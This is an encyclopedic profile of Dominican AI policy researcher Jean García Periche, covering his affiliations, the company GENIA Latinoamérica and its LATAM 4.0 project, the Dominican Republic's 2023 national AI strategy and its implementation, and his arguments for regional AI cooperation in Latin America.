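# Jean García Periche: Dominican AI policy researcher and president of GENIA Latinoamérica

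## Who is Jean García Periche, and how did he come to work on AI policy?

Jean García Periche is a Dominican researcher on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He has been president of GENIA Latinoamérica, a private company that wants the countries of Latin America to develop AI as a region. His main contribution to Dominican AI policy was his work on the national AI strategy, the Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ENIA), as a consultant to a development bank. President Luis Abinader launched the strategy in October 2023. In his foreword to the strategy, Abinader names LATAM 4.0, a GENIA project, as the country's way of leading a regional AI ecosystem.

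A national AI strategy is a government's published plan for how the country will use, develop and regulate AI. It sets goals and assigns tasks but is not a law, and ministries still have to find the money and write the rules. *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2023), from the state's digital agency, OGTIC, has chapters on objectives, an action plan, financing, monitoring and indicators. In *ENIA*, López (2025), the strategy's coordinator at OGTIC, gives the agency's English name as the Government Office for Information and Communication Technologies.

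The government had committed to an AI strategy in June 2022 as part of a broader innovation policy. Two development banks then supported the drafting. CAF helped with the method, and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI) hired an expert in AI policy, according to OGTIC. García Periche was almost certainly that expert, because he is the only person in the credits with the title of CABEI consultant. The credits also give his title at GENIA.

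GENIA is a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose.

### Education

The main records of García Periche's training and affiliations are two short, undated profiles. He wrote one in the first person for the website of the University of Oxford's Latin American Centre. The other, *Jean García Periche*, is an unsigned entry that cites no sources on The Org, a site that publishes company organisation charts.

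The Org credits him with "advanced studies" in AI, cognitive science and public administration at institutions including Stanford University and Singularity University. It does not match the subjects to the schools or give a degree or year. Singularity University is a company that runs executive courses and start-up programmes and does not award accredited degrees, so whatever he took there was a course of that kind. Stanford grants degrees but also sells short courses to professionals, and "advanced studies" could describe either, so it is unclear whether he holds a Stanford degree. Neither profile mentions where he took his first degree.

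His connection with Oxford is also unclear. His University of Oxford profile describes research on the use of AI in global governance, on regional integration in Latin America, and on "the epistemology of transhumanism and virtual minds", which is roughly the theory of knowledge applied to technologically altered humans and to minds that exist in software. He does not call himself a student, a fellow or a member of staff there, whereas a master's student's profile on the same site begins with her degree (an MSc in Latin American Studies) and her college. He is not among the nineteen new master's students named in a photograph caption in the university's *Meet our new cohort*, probably from the academic year 2024–25, but the photograph covers only one intake and perhaps not all of it. His profile lists research interests without a degree, which would suit a visiting researcher, but this is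 a guess from the form of the page. The profile existed by June 2025, when a copy was stored, and he could have written it well before then.

### Early career and the organisations he founded

Few dates are available, so only part of García Periche's career can be put in order. The only position he describes as past is "AI Policy Affiliate" at The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Such organisations generally use "affiliate" for outside contributors rather than employees. He does not give dates or duties for the role, or say whether it was paid.

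He also founded two organisations. The Org lists him as the founder of the Centro de Innovación Política (Centre for Political Innovation, or Policy Innovation) and says its purpose is to promote technological innovation and regulatory frameworks. In his University of Oxford profile, he describes the second, E-Quality, as a centre that teaches digital skills and aims to improve the quality of education with AI. Neither profile mentions a course that E-Quality taught, a publication from the Centro, or the year he started either one, so they are not enough evidence to treat the two as established institutions.

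The consultancy for CABEI is the best documented step in his career, because a government publication records it. He did the work between the innovation policy of June 2022 and the launch of the ENIA in October 2023. He was by then president of GENIA, and press coverage of the launch identified him as such. The credits do not show how the bank chose him. His earlier interest in public administration and technology regulation fits the assignment, but the order of events before 2022 is too uncertain to show that one led to the other.

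The Org goes further and describes the consultancy as "developing the region's first national AI strategy". That is true only if the region is defined narrowly. Abinader claims in the foreword that the Dominican Republic was the first country in Central America to launch one, and Brazil and Chile had published theirs by 2021. The exaggeration is a reason for caution about the rest of the entry, including the parts on his education and fellowships that have no second source.

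### Fellowships and affiliations

Of García Periche's affiliations, AI Connect is the best documented, at least as a programme. The US State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy funded it through a grant, and the GeoTech Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, ran it. It aimed to help low- and middle-income countries take a fuller part in international discussions on the responsible use of AI, according to a description that the Stimson Center republished. The programme took its principles from the AI recommendations of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and brought together people from government, universities, companies and civil society.

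García Periche calls himself a member of AI Connect, while The Org calls him an "AI Connect Fellow at the Atlantic Council". "Member" is the safer description because "Fellow" could suggest a research post at the think tank, and the programme's known participants had jobs elsewhere and joined its events.

The session closest to his own subject shows what taking part could involve. On 29 June 2023 the programme held its fourteenth webinar, on AI in the Western Hemisphere. The Atlantic Council's summary describes a first panel on which two participants presented work from the region:

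- Rodrigo Durán, of Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, gave early findings from an index that compares 12 Latin American countries on matters such as research investment, adoption and governance.
- María Isabel Mejía Jaramillo, of CAF, spoke about uses of AI in the public sector and about plans for a regional AI council.

A second panel had speakers from Brazil's data protection authority, the Inter-American Development Bank, the State Department, the US aid agency USAID and a Mexican policy organisation. They discussed Brazil's proposed AI law, pilot projects in Costa Rica, and a Mexican state's effort to reduce bias in a system that predicts which students will drop out. The Atlantic Council does not name García Periche among the speakers or moderators, though he may have been in the audience.

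His second Washington affiliation is with the Stimson Center, also a foreign-policy think tank, where The Org lists him as a Responsible AI Fellow. The fellowship is part of a project called Global Perspectives: Responsible AI Partnership. The Stimson Center interviewed two other fellows, Abigail Aryaputra Sudarman and Branka Panic, after they attended the AI for Good summit, a United Nations event in Geneva, in July 2025. Sudarman runs KORIKA, an Indonesian AI association, and Panic runs AI for Peace, a think tank she founded. Both had kept these jobs, so the fellowship seems to be a part-time role for practitioners rather than a staff position.

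In the interview they discussed AI safety, the environmental impact of large models and the gap between countries with and without computing power. Panic said only 32 countries have meaningful capacity. This inequality is close to GENIA's stated concerns, so García Periche would be a natural choice for such a group. But the interview does not mention him, and his University of Oxford profile omits the fellowship, though he may have written the profile before he became a fellow. So far, The Org is the only source for the fellowship.

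The remaining titles are harder to interpret. García Periche describes himself as a Global Ambassador for the European Union's AI4Gov Network. AI4Gov is also the name of an executive master's programme in AI for the public sector, according to the Creative Bureaucracy Festival's profile of a Peruvian policymaker who was studying on it. If the network grew out of that programme, "ambassador" probably means a volunteer who promotes it, and he may have been a student there, which would account for some of the studies in AI and public administration. Both the link to the programme and these inferences from it are conjecture, since he describes neither the network nor his duties.

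García Periche is on the executive board of the Global AI Ethics Institute, according to The Org. In his own profile, he writes only that he serves on the institute, and adds that he is on the global advisory board of the International Group of Artificial Intelligence. Board members usually have their main work elsewhere. Neither profile lists a decision, paper or event that came out of either role.

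### Present role

The last firmly dated evidence that García Periche was president of GENIA is from 11 October 2023, when EnSegundos.do's *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023) quoted him under that title. The presidency is separate from the post of CEO, the title under which Felipe Castro Quiles signed the company's *Response to Request for Information*, a letter from GENIA Latinoamérica to the US standards agency NIST about an executive order of 30 October 2023.

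The University of Oxford profile, which dates from June 2025 at the latest, still lists García Periche as GENIA's president. OGTIC's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2026), a copy of the strategy in a July 2026 upload folder on a Dominican government site, does too. But it reproduces the credits of a 2023 document, so it is not evidence that he held the post in 2026.

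## What is GENIA Latinoamérica, and what has it done?

GENIA Latinoamérica's clearest success was the Dominican government's adoption of LATAM 4.0 in October 2023. The company later sent recommendations on AI standards to NIST. Its record is otherwise thin, and the profiles of its president and its chief executive list no GENIA product, research paper or investor. By 2026 the chief executive was running a company with a similar name.

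### Founding and leadership

GENIA existed by 11 October 2023, when the government announced its agreement with the company, but neither leader's profile gives a founding date or place. It was probably a US company. In the letter to NIST, Castro Quiles put "P.B.C." after its name, short for public benefit corporation, a legal form in US state law. He also gave a phone number with a Miami area code and called the United States "our nation".

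The two men may have founded GENIA together, but neither says so. In his University of Oxford profile, García Periche calls himself the founder of E-Quality but only the president of GENIA. Castro Quiles says he founded three other companies and is "co-founder of the LATAM 4.0 project". García Periche is the most likely other co-founder of that project.

Before coming to the company, Castro Quiles ran Emerging Rule, which applies AI to school education. He had earlier earned a business degree and then an MBA at the Universidad del Sagrado Corazón in Puerto Rico, according to The Org's *Felipe Castro Quiles*. His AI training seems to have come from short courses, including a certificate in machine learning from Stanford in 2017 and one in deep learning in 2018.

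García Periche spoke for GENIA at the Dominican launch and had already worked on the government's strategy, while Castro Quiles signed the letter to the US government. They may have divided the work so that García Periche handled Latin American policy and Castro Quiles ran the business and its American contacts, but neither has described such an arrangement.

### The NASA connection

García Periche describes GENIA as "incubated at NASA Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley". This probably refers to a start-up programme of Singularity University, which had its campus on the Ames site, rather than to help from NASA itself. Such programmes give young companies advice and contacts, and sometimes office space or money.

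Castro Quiles completed Singularity University's "Ventures Incubator at NASA Ames Research Center" in September 2018, according to The Org. This description suggests that NASA provided the site, and there is no evidence that it chose, funded or advised GENIA. GENIA may not have taken part at all, because The Org does not name the company that Castro Quiles brought to the programme. He may have gone with Emerging Rule and started GENIA later. García Periche also studied at Singularity University, so the two could have met there, though that is a guess.

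### LATAM 4.0

LATAM 4.0 takes its name from "Industry 4.0", a common term for the use of automation, connected devices and data analysis in production. The plan began inside the Dominican Republic. The government would form a coalition with companies, universities and civil society organisations, and the coalition would create two centres, as EnSegundos.do reported:

- A talent hub, #YoSoyFuturoRD ("I am the future, DR"), would train people to work with AI and carry out research projects.
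- A data hub would have the equipment to store, process and analyse large amounts of data.

The coalition would then form an alliance with other Latin American countries and export technology to them.

OGTIC wanted the talent hub to do joint research with companies and universities elsewhere in the region. This work would fall under a regional AI strategy, which the partners would first have to write.

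Sharing data and computing power is harder. OGTIC planned for the data hub to store and process data for other countries. Yet one of the strategy's three objectives is to keep Dominican data inside the country, on the grounds that foreign servers could compromise its security. A neighbouring government that reasoned the same way would not send its data to the Dominican Republic. In his foreword, President Abinader describes the data hub as decentralised and as a basis for "collaborative" AI models. He may have meant that each country would keep its data at home and help train a shared model, known as federated learning, which would avoid this problem, but he does not go into detail.

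The strategy is also inconsistent about what "regional" means. The foreword and executive summary describe the Regional Scale pillar as cooperation between countries, but the overview of the four pillars describes it as spreading AI to every part of the Dominican Republic. This could be a drafting slip, but it suggests that the international plan was still loosely defined when the government published the strategy.

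The commercial case for the project was the size of the Latin American market. At the launch, María Isabel Mejía of CAF put the region's economy at more than $5 trillion and projected that its AI market would generate $500 billion by 2030. Joel Santos, the minister of the presidency, also uses the $500 billion figure in his foreword to the strategy and attributes it to the consultancy PwC. In the foreword, however, it is Latin America's share, about 3%, of the $15.7 trillion that AI would add to the world economy by 2030. Such an estimate covers gains in every industry that uses AI, so it is a poor guide to what a Dominican data hub could earn.

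It is not clear who would have paid for LATAM 4.0. The government's press release, reproduced in English in Dominican Republic Live's *Abinader heads launch of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gives no budget for it. Hostos Rizik, CABEI's director for the Dominican Republic, mentioned funds the bank had approved for the AI strategy, but the release does not connect them with LATAM 4.0 or either hub. The bank's known contribution was to hire a consultant, which costs far less than a data centre for several countries. The release also does not name any company, university or other country that had agreed to join.

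LATAM 4.0 later received some publicity in the United States. Thinkers360's *Felipe Castro Quiles*, a profile on a site where experts advertise their services, describes the project as "featured in The Atlantic in partnership with Google". The feature was probably sponsored content, because magazines often use "in partnership with" to label articles that an advertiser pays for. Google's part in it would not mean that Google funded LATAM 4.0 or joined the coalition. The profile also calls Castro Quiles a "quoted expert" in the feature, so at least some of the feature's information probably came from him, and it is better evidence that the project received publicity than that it made progress.

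### The letter to NIST

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a plan to work with other countries on technical standards for AI, which are agreed definitions, test methods and procedures that make products comparable and safer. NIST asked the public for suggestions, and Castro Quiles replied on GENIA's behalf.

Castro Quiles's recommendations were very general, and he did not propose any terms or definitions. On terminology, GENIA Latinoamérica asked for "inclusive language" that would reflect the cultural diversity of the United States and its growing Hispanic population. The company also wanted the standards' language to support a regional AI strategy for the Americas.

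He called for data guidelines that respect cultural differences and for "sophisticated algorithms" to reduce bias, but did not name a dataset, a method or a way to measure the reduction. His most practical suggestion was that regional partners help write the guidelines through the State Department, though he did not name any.

He advised that governance standards should pay particular attention to underserved populations and to differences between jurisdictions, and that governments, companies, academics and community representatives should work on them together. He also argued that including Latin American partners and US minorities would make AI systems fairer and help the economy grow. The letter's section on costs and ease of implementation gives no cost figures. Its only statistic, a projection that Hispanics will make up 29% of the US population by 2050, links to a Pew Research Center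 page from February 2008.

NIST could have done little with this. GENIA's concern about bias was reasonable, but a standards body needs testable proposals, such as requiring developers to report error rates for each group of users.

Castro Quiles also promoted regional cooperation to Washington, telling NIST that partners in the Western Hemisphere could put "US influence at the forefront of AI innovation". In the Dominican strategy, by contrast, OGTIC wanted the country to depend less on foreign technology and to act in global AI governance independently of the great centres of power. A Dominican government could work closely with American companies while building its own capacity, but the two aims conflict once someone has to decide whose servers hold the data and who controls the models.

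### House Resolution 649

The regional strategy that Castro Quiles recommended to NIST came from a resolution that Adriano Espaillat, a Dominican-born Democrat from New York, submitted to the US House of Representatives on 8 August 2023. GENIA's later letter repeats almost word for word a line in the resolution's preamble about the Western Hemisphere's diverse population as a "prime resource for AI development and research". Castro Quiles most likely copied it. GENIA could have helped Espaillat with the text, but the resolution does not mention the company.

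The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 649* (2023), has seven points. The first praises the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five principles for automated systems. Others declare that inclusive AI, and its safe development in the Western Hemisphere, should be priorities of US policy. Espaillat's main requests were for the United States to:

- support a regional AI strategy for the Americas
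- seek a ratified agreement, at home and abroad, on the design and use of automated systems
- spend money from its development agencies on AI education, training, infrastructure and research in the region
- support common ethical frameworks, standards and regulations
- work more closely with bodies such as the Organization of American States and the Inter-American Development Bank.

The request for development money mattered most for a project like LATAM 4.0, which had no announced source of funds. But Espaillat did not specify an amount or name a project that should receive the money.

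The preamble warns of "digital colonialism", by which Espaillat meant that a few countries outside the hemisphere would develop and control most of the AI that people in the hemisphere use. In the Dominican strategy, OGTIC uses nearly the same phrase to describe large technology companies taking users' data and giving almost nothing back. Only OGTIC's definition can apply to American companies. A regional coalition would have to decide which of these it was trying to prevent, because much of the region's technology comes from the United States.

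Early in 2024, Espaillat argued for the resolution in a New York Daily News article written with Rose Pierre-Louis, the director of New York University's McSilver Institute, which researches poverty. The institute republished it in *Rep. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis outline “regional strategy for ethical AI”*. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis cite a study of systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, which had error rates below 1% for light-skinned men and up to 35% for darker-skinned women. This example is much more useful than anything in GENIA's letter because a standard could require companies to measure and publish such gaps.

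They were less careful about what the resolution could do, writing that it "will develop and implement" a regional strategy. It could not have done so even if the House had passed it. PolicySoup's *H. Res. 836 (119th) Bill Overview* explains that a resolution of this type goes only to the House, is not legally binding, and does not change law or spending.

FastDemocracy's *HRes 649* (2023) shows no further action on the resolution after it was introduced and referred, on the same day, to the committees on foreign affairs and on science. The resolution lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Espaillat submitted a resolution with the same title, House Resolution 836, on 28 October 2025. LegiScan's *US HR836* (2025) lists him as the only sponsor and shows the resolution as pending in the Foreign Affairs Committee.

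### What GENIA delivered, and its status in 2026

García Periche calls GENIA a research and development platform, but the company's documented output consists of its agreement with the Dominican government and its letter to NIST. The strategy is not a GENIA product, because García Periche worked on it as CABEI's consultant. The closest thing to a product is a test version that he announced in a 2024 talk in Utah. No second government is known to have joined LATAM 4.0. GENIA may have done unpublicised work, but a company that develops AI would normally have a model, a dataset or a paper to show after several years.

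Castro Quiles has also published his own work, separate from GENIA's research, on how inherited assumptions limit people and communities. Thinkers360 lists an August 2025 book about "broken mindsets" and a June 2026 article in which he presents a mathematical version of the book's theory, with a working paper and a computer simulation.

It is unclear whether GENIA Latinoamérica was still operating in 2026. The Org still lists Castro Quiles as chief executive of GENIA Latinoamérica, in an undated entry whose most recent event is from February 2023. His Thinkers360 profile, which dates from June 2026 or later, lists him as founder and chief executive of GENIA Americas Corporation, gives 2026 as that company's founding date and places him in Jacksonville, Florida. The profile still credits him with LATAM 4.0 but does not include GENIA Latinoamérica among his companies.

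GENIA Americas is probably a successor to GENIA Latinoamérica, or at least a second attempt at the same idea, since the two share a name and a chief executive. However, Castro Quiles does not say whether the new company took over the old one's agreements, staff or assets, and the old one may still exist. State company registers would show whether GENIA Latinoamérica has closed or changed its name. The profile does not mention García Periche, so there is no evidence that he has a role in the new company.

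## What did he contribute to the Dominican national AI strategy?

García Periche was the outside expert on a strategy that government officials directed, and he probably wrote a good part of its technical content. The clearest link between the text and his own work is LATAM 4.0, which the government adopted as one of the strategy's objectives. The ENIA was still official policy in 2026, but few of its larger projects had a known result.

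### How the government wrote it

Abinader approved the National Innovation Policy 2030 in May 2022, according to Presidencia de la República Dominicana's *Decreto 498-23* (2023), which later put the ENIA into force. The policy included a commitment to an AI strategy. To meet it, OGTIC worked with the Innovation Cabinet, a committee of ministries and agencies that coordinates digital policy under the Ministry of the Presidency. Bartolomé Pujals was both director general of OGTIC and executive director of the cabinet.

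From 5 to 7 June 2023, the two bodies held working sessions to set the strategy's pillars and objectives and collect investment proposals. The sessions included groups on ethics, talent, data and infrastructure, and research, as well as a high-level group. Diario Digital RD's *Gobierno inicia trabajo para la elaborar estrategia nacional de inteligencia artificial* (2023) lists ministries, universities, the central bank and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Huawei among the participants.

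The high-level group eventually included both houses of Congress and the Supreme Court. Their support mattered because some of the plans, such as a stronger data protection law, needed legislation. OGTIC also held a public consultation and says hundreds of people took part in the process as a whole. The office does not identify a proposal that changed the text, so the consultation's effect is hard to judge.

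CABEI (2023) says the bank helped define the strategy's main areas and objectives and identify the actions and conditions needed to carry it out. The bank does not name its consultant, but this is the best available description of García Periche's job. It suggests he worked on the strategy's structure as well as its wording. He would not have decided the structure alone, since the June sessions had the same task.

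### His place in the credits

García Periche is listed first in a block of the credits with two headings, "technical content" (*contenido técnico*) and "technical support" (*acompañamiento técnico*). The first heading probably applies to him, because CABEI hired him for his expertise and the others listed are the government's own team. Some of those officials may share the credit for content.

OGTIC's 2023 copy lists eleven people after him in the block, including Pujals, his chief of staff Diana Rivas Reyes, and Melissa Muñoz Suro, OGTIC's director of innovation. The 2026 copy adds four names. Other credits cover technical coordination, technical review, editing and design, and include José David Montilla, the deputy minister for the digital agenda.

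Muñoz Suro has a strong claim to have led the work. *Melissa Michelle Muñoz Suro*, a short biography from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, credits her with leading the strategy's development. People often supply such biographies themselves, but the strategy's credits support this one by listing her twice. Pujals and Rivas Reyes are also listed twice, and García Periche once. He is the only outside consultant listed, so his part was not minor, but it would be wrong to call him the strategy's author.

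### The launch and the claim to be first

Abinader launched the ENIA and approved it by decree on 11 October 2023. The decree keeps the strategy in force until the end of 2030 and lets the Innovation Cabinet update it every year. Government agencies must coordinate their AI projects with the cabinet and include them in their own plans. Abinader also told the budget office to seek money for the priority projects in each year's budget bill. He did not set an amount, and OGTIC gives no total cost in the strategy, so the projects had to compete for funds every year.

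At the launch, Abinader called the Dominican Republic the first country "in Central America and the Caribbean" with an AI strategy, En Segundos reported. In his foreword to the strategy, he makes that claim only for Central America. The country is in the Caribbean, but it belongs to the Central American Integration System, a regional bloc, which is presumably why he counts it as Central American.

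The claim about Central America is probably right. Costa Rica launched its strategy in 2024, and Honduras still had none that year, according to *Ficha Honduras* (2024), a country profile from the regional Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial. The claim about the Caribbean is harder to confirm because the region has many small states, but no earlier national strategy there is known.

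### The four pillars

The strategy has three main pillars and a fourth, Regional Scale, that applies to all of them. OGTIC set targets for 2025, 2027 and 2030. Each pillar has at least one concrete commitment:

- Intelligent Government covers the rules for AI and its use in public services. OGTIC wanted 25% of ministries, general directorates, and the judicial and legislative branches to use AI by 2025, and 70% by 2030.
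- The talent and innovation hub was to offer certificates in basic AI skills to 10,000 students.
- OGTIC planned to build the data hub between 2023 and 2025, using a loan from development banks.
- Regional Scale included a new international research agency, the Latin American Council for Innovation and Knowledge (CLIC), which was to open in 2024. Half of the countries in Latin America were to take part by 2025, and all of them by 2030.

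The membership target for the CLIC was unrealistic. Governments usually need years to negotiate and ratify a new international body, and OGTIC allowed about one year. The targets for the CLIC's work were much lower, at one joint project by 2025 and ten by 2030.

The spending plan draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's argument that governments should direct research funding at specific social problems, or "missions". OGTIC's examples include better health services and more efficient farming. A state innovation fund and private investors would pay for such projects together. The wider innovation policy aimed to raise research spending to 1% of GDP by 2030.

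OGTIC counts 50 initiatives in the action plan but lists 55. Only one is for the data hub, although the financing chapter makes it a priority. A loan, a computing centre and a shared data system would normally each need their own deadlines and people in charge, so the hub was one of the least developed parts of the plan.

Some of the indicators are also poor measures of progress. The "AI Adoption Index" includes the share of students who have learned about cybersecurity, which is a different subject. Another target depends on the World Bank's Doing Business report, which the bank discontinued in 2021. OGTIC is the source for most of the ENIA-specific indicators, so it would largely be evaluating its own work.

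### GENIA's programme and the memorandum

The strategy is closest to GENIA's programme in objective 7.1.1, which commits the government to LATAM 4.0 by name. There, OGTIC describes promoting technology exports "por toda Latinoamérica" (throughout Latin America) in almost the same words as En Segundos' account of the government's agreement with GENIA, and it repeats the wording in the strategy's description of the talent hub. These passages probably share a source, but it is unclear whether GENIA or the government wrote them first.

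Other passages match García Periche's interests. The strategy calls for a regional ban on autonomous weapons, and its introduction discusses superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. OGTIC cites a study in which half of the experts expected this by 2040. Superintelligence was an unusual subject for a national strategy in 2023, and it is close to the research on "virtual minds" in his University of Oxford profile. He may well have written the passage on superintelligence, but the credits do not list authors by chapter.

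At the launch, Abinader announced that the Ministry of the Presidency, OGTIC and GENIA had signed a memorandum of understanding to create LATAM 4.0. Such a memorandum usually states the parties' intentions without obliging them to spend money. Since LATAM 4.0 covered both hubs, GENIA had a role, at least nominally, in two of the three main pillars. In the strategy, however, OGTIC mentions GENIA only in the credits, and the action plan puts the Innovation Cabinet in charge of LATAM 4.0.

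García Periche was therefore both a consultant on the strategy and president of the company that agreed to help carry out part of it. The credits list both roles. Neither CABEI nor En Segundos explains how the government chose GENIA as a partner, and no other account is known.

### Implementation up to 2026

Honduras is LATAM 4.0's only known foreign partner. Its government signed an agreement with the Dominican Republic to carry out the project, according to *Honduras Joins LATAM 4.0*, an undated Marcasur article by the Honduran law firm Bufete Mejía & Asociados. The two governments planned to train 1,000 young people in AI, 500 from each country. The Honduran science minister, Luther C. Harry, saw the project as a path to "technological sovereignty" for Latin America.

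The agreement shows that LATAM 4.0 continued after the launch, but it is unclear whether any of the training took place. Honduras could not have offered much computing power. The law firm warns of the country's limited infrastructure and poor data, and the Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial ranked it 19th in 2024, with 23.73 points. The article does not mention GENIA, and it is unknown what became of the company's own memorandum.

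A new Directorate General of Innovation and Digital Development was supposed to take charge of the strategy in 2024, but it apparently had not done so by April 2026. An entry from that month in the OECD's database of AI policies, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA)* (2026), still lists OGTIC as the lead agency, working with the Innovation Cabinet. The Dominican Republic's own contact point added the entry, so it is a good guide to who was officially responsible but not to how much they had achieved.

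It is also unclear whether the government took out the loan for the data hub or built any of it. On 14 October 2025, the government signed a memorandum with NVIDIA, the American company that makes most of the chips used to train AI. The aim was to speed up the strategy in areas such as health, education and transport, according to Dominican Today's *Government and NVIDIA sign memorandum to promote AI training, innovation, and research* (2025). That aim suggests that much of the work remained two years after the strategy's launch.

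The agreement with NVIDIA also provides for a Center of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for training and research, according to DR1's *Presidency announces landmark AI partnership with NVIDIA, launching regional center of excellence* (2025). The ENIA already included a centre of excellence for AI in public administration, due in 2026. The government may have expected NVIDIA to help it meet that commitment.

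NVIDIA fits the strategy's technical plans because OGTIC wanted the data hub to have graphics processors, the company's main product. But a centre built around one American supplier could work against the strategy's political goal of technological independence. The government nevertheless presented the agreement as a foundation for "digital sovereignty".

In a 2025 statement to the United Nations, the Dominican Republic said that an agreement, probably the one with NVIDIA, would help it follow up on the ENIA. It called the strategy "recién aprobada" (recently approved), although Abinader had approved it about two years earlier.

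The clearest progress was in regional diplomacy. The strategy had committed the country to taking an active part in regional discussions on AI ethics led by CAF and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. On 25 and 26 June 2026 the government hosted a ministerial summit on the subject. The *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) approved a plan for 2026–2027 that covers regulation, jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and infrastructure. The summit was the third in a series, so it did not depend on LATAM 4.0. The CLIC, the agency meant to lead regional research, is not known to have opened.

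### Outside assessments

OGTIC published UNESCO's readiness study in March 2024 as *Estado del Ecosistema de Inteligencia Artificial en la República Dominicana*. The study's method assesses a country's laws, skills, economy and infrastructure but does not produce a ranking. OGTIC carried out the study with UNESCO and CAF and intended to use it to improve the ENIA. Because OGTIC was also responsible for the strategy, the assessment was not fully independent. It was also awkward that the study came after the strategy, since a government would ideally find out what it lacks before it sets targets.

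The Dominican Republic came first among the nine Caribbean countries in the first Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries in total. Diario Digital RD's *El país obtiene un destacado puntaje y reafirma su compromiso* (2024) reports the ranking and credits it to the ENIA. The strategy was only nine months old when the article appeared in July 2024, so the result probably reflected commitments on paper more than working programmes. The regional ranking also compares the country with only eight others.

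The Latin American AI Index has a similar limitation. Honduras received zero on one governance measure because it had no national strategy or policy. By the same rule, the Dominican Republic would gain points for publishing the ENIA even if it carried out none of the projects.

Saillant, a Dominican AI expert, was more critical. In En Segundos' *Experto analiza retos de los dominicanos con la inteligencia artificial* (2024), he said that parts of the strategy were already out of date by July 2024. He recommended a review every one to three months, with advice from specialists in economics, ethics and technology as well as politicians. Monthly rewrites would leave agencies little time to act on the strategy, but the yearly update that the decree allows would have been reasonable. The government does not seem to have made one, since the copy of the strategy from July 2026 still schedules projects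 for 2023 and 2024, including the opening of the CLIC.

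## What does he argue about AI and Latin America's place in the world?

García Periche's main public argument is that AI will help determine the rules of world politics in this century, and that Latin America should respond as a region. He also wants the region's governments to ban weapons that choose and attack people on their own. There is no known signed article, long interview or recorded talk by him in the Dominican press or from the think tanks he lists as affiliations. The sources for his views are his University of Oxford profile, a newspaper's one-sentence paraphrase of what he said at the ENIA launch, and a critical essay by a student who heard him speak in 2024. GENIA's letter to NIST is not evidence of his views, because Castro Quiles signed it.

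### The case for regional action

At the launch, García Periche said that AI had become a geopolitical matter and would be crucial in defining the rules of the world order this century, according to EnSegundos.do. He therefore wanted people to see the Dominican Republic as an important regional player. EnSegundos.do does not report which rules he meant, but they could include technical standards, limits on chip exports or treaties on military AI.

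His argument also depends on the premise that a small state cannot shape such rules alone. He is not on record as saying this, but it would explain his interest in regional integration. At the same event, María Isabel Mejía of CAF said that Latin America as a whole is the world's fourth-largest economy. No single country in the region has an economy that large.

The conclusion that Latin America should act jointly was also government policy. At a September 2023 summit in Havana of the G77 and China, a large group of developing countries, Abinader called for joint action to make Latin America and the Caribbean a centre of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". According to Noticentro, he said a coalition would work towards a regional AI strategy based on shared values. García Periche was probably still working on the ENIA at the time, but there is no evidence that he helped with the speech.

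Joint action is the hardest part, because neighbouring governments often want different things. In *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, Levy Daniel (2025) gives an example: Brazil seemed to favour regulation, while Argentina's government was promoting a lack of it to attract investors. She warns that new governments in the region often drop their predecessors' commitments, and that nothing forces countries to follow the regional declarations they sign.

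Levy Daniel still supports cooperation, for more specific reasons than García Periche is known to have given. Governments could agree on what AI safety means and study problems they share, such as misleading answers from AI models in Spanish. Countries that can't afford their own AI safety institutes could support regional ones. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* adds an economic reason, which is that common rules would prevent regulatory arbitrage, where companies move to whichever country has the weakest rules. No country can solve that problem alone, so preventing arbitrage is a better argument for regional action than a general appeal to geopolitics.

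A regional plan would still depend on what each government can do at home. In *Latin America in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miranda Delgado (2026) lists stronger state capacity among the region's pressing needs.

### Latam-GPT as a test

Latam-GPT is the best available test of whether Latin American countries can develop AI together. It is an open-source language model trained on Latin American data, and Chile launched it on 10 February 2026. According to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CENIA led the work and more than 50 institutions took part.

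The project's aims overlap with García Periche's. In AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026), Chile's science minister, Aldo Valle, said the project would fight "prejudices" and stop AI from portraying Latin America as always looking the same. The project was also meant to give the region a more prominent place in global AI, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *What Is Latin America Bringing to AI Development?* (2026).

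Latam-GPT supports the practical part of his argument, since institutions in the region built it together. But they worked through a research centre with a specific project, while LATAM 4.0 began with a coalition that still had to agree on what to build. Neither García Periche nor GENIA is known to have worked on Latam-GPT.

The model is weaker evidence that cooperation brings political influence. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, an essay by a Brazilian researcher on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Latin American countries as consumers with little control over computing power, access to models or the rules for their use. The model was designed to make the region more independent, but it relied partly on an American technology company. The essay names CAF and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, as the project's large funders.

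The Brazilian researcher also found no systematic safety evaluations of Latam-GPT, no tests for dangerous capabilities and no results from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is a missed opportunity because the region can contribute to AI safety. Models' safeguards often weaken in languages with little training data, and fixes made in English frequently fail to carry over. A Brazilian group has already built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese, and found that whether a model refuses a harmful request can depend heavily on which minority group the request targets.

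### The Utah talk

In 2024 García Periche gave a talk called "AI governance in the Global South: Lessons from Latin America". The only known account is *My Thoughts On* (Everett, 2024), an essay dated 22 September 2024 and written for an undergraduate course in international relations at Utah State University. The talk probably took place there, though Everett does not name the venue. There is no known recording of the talk, or reply to the essay from García Periche or GENIA.

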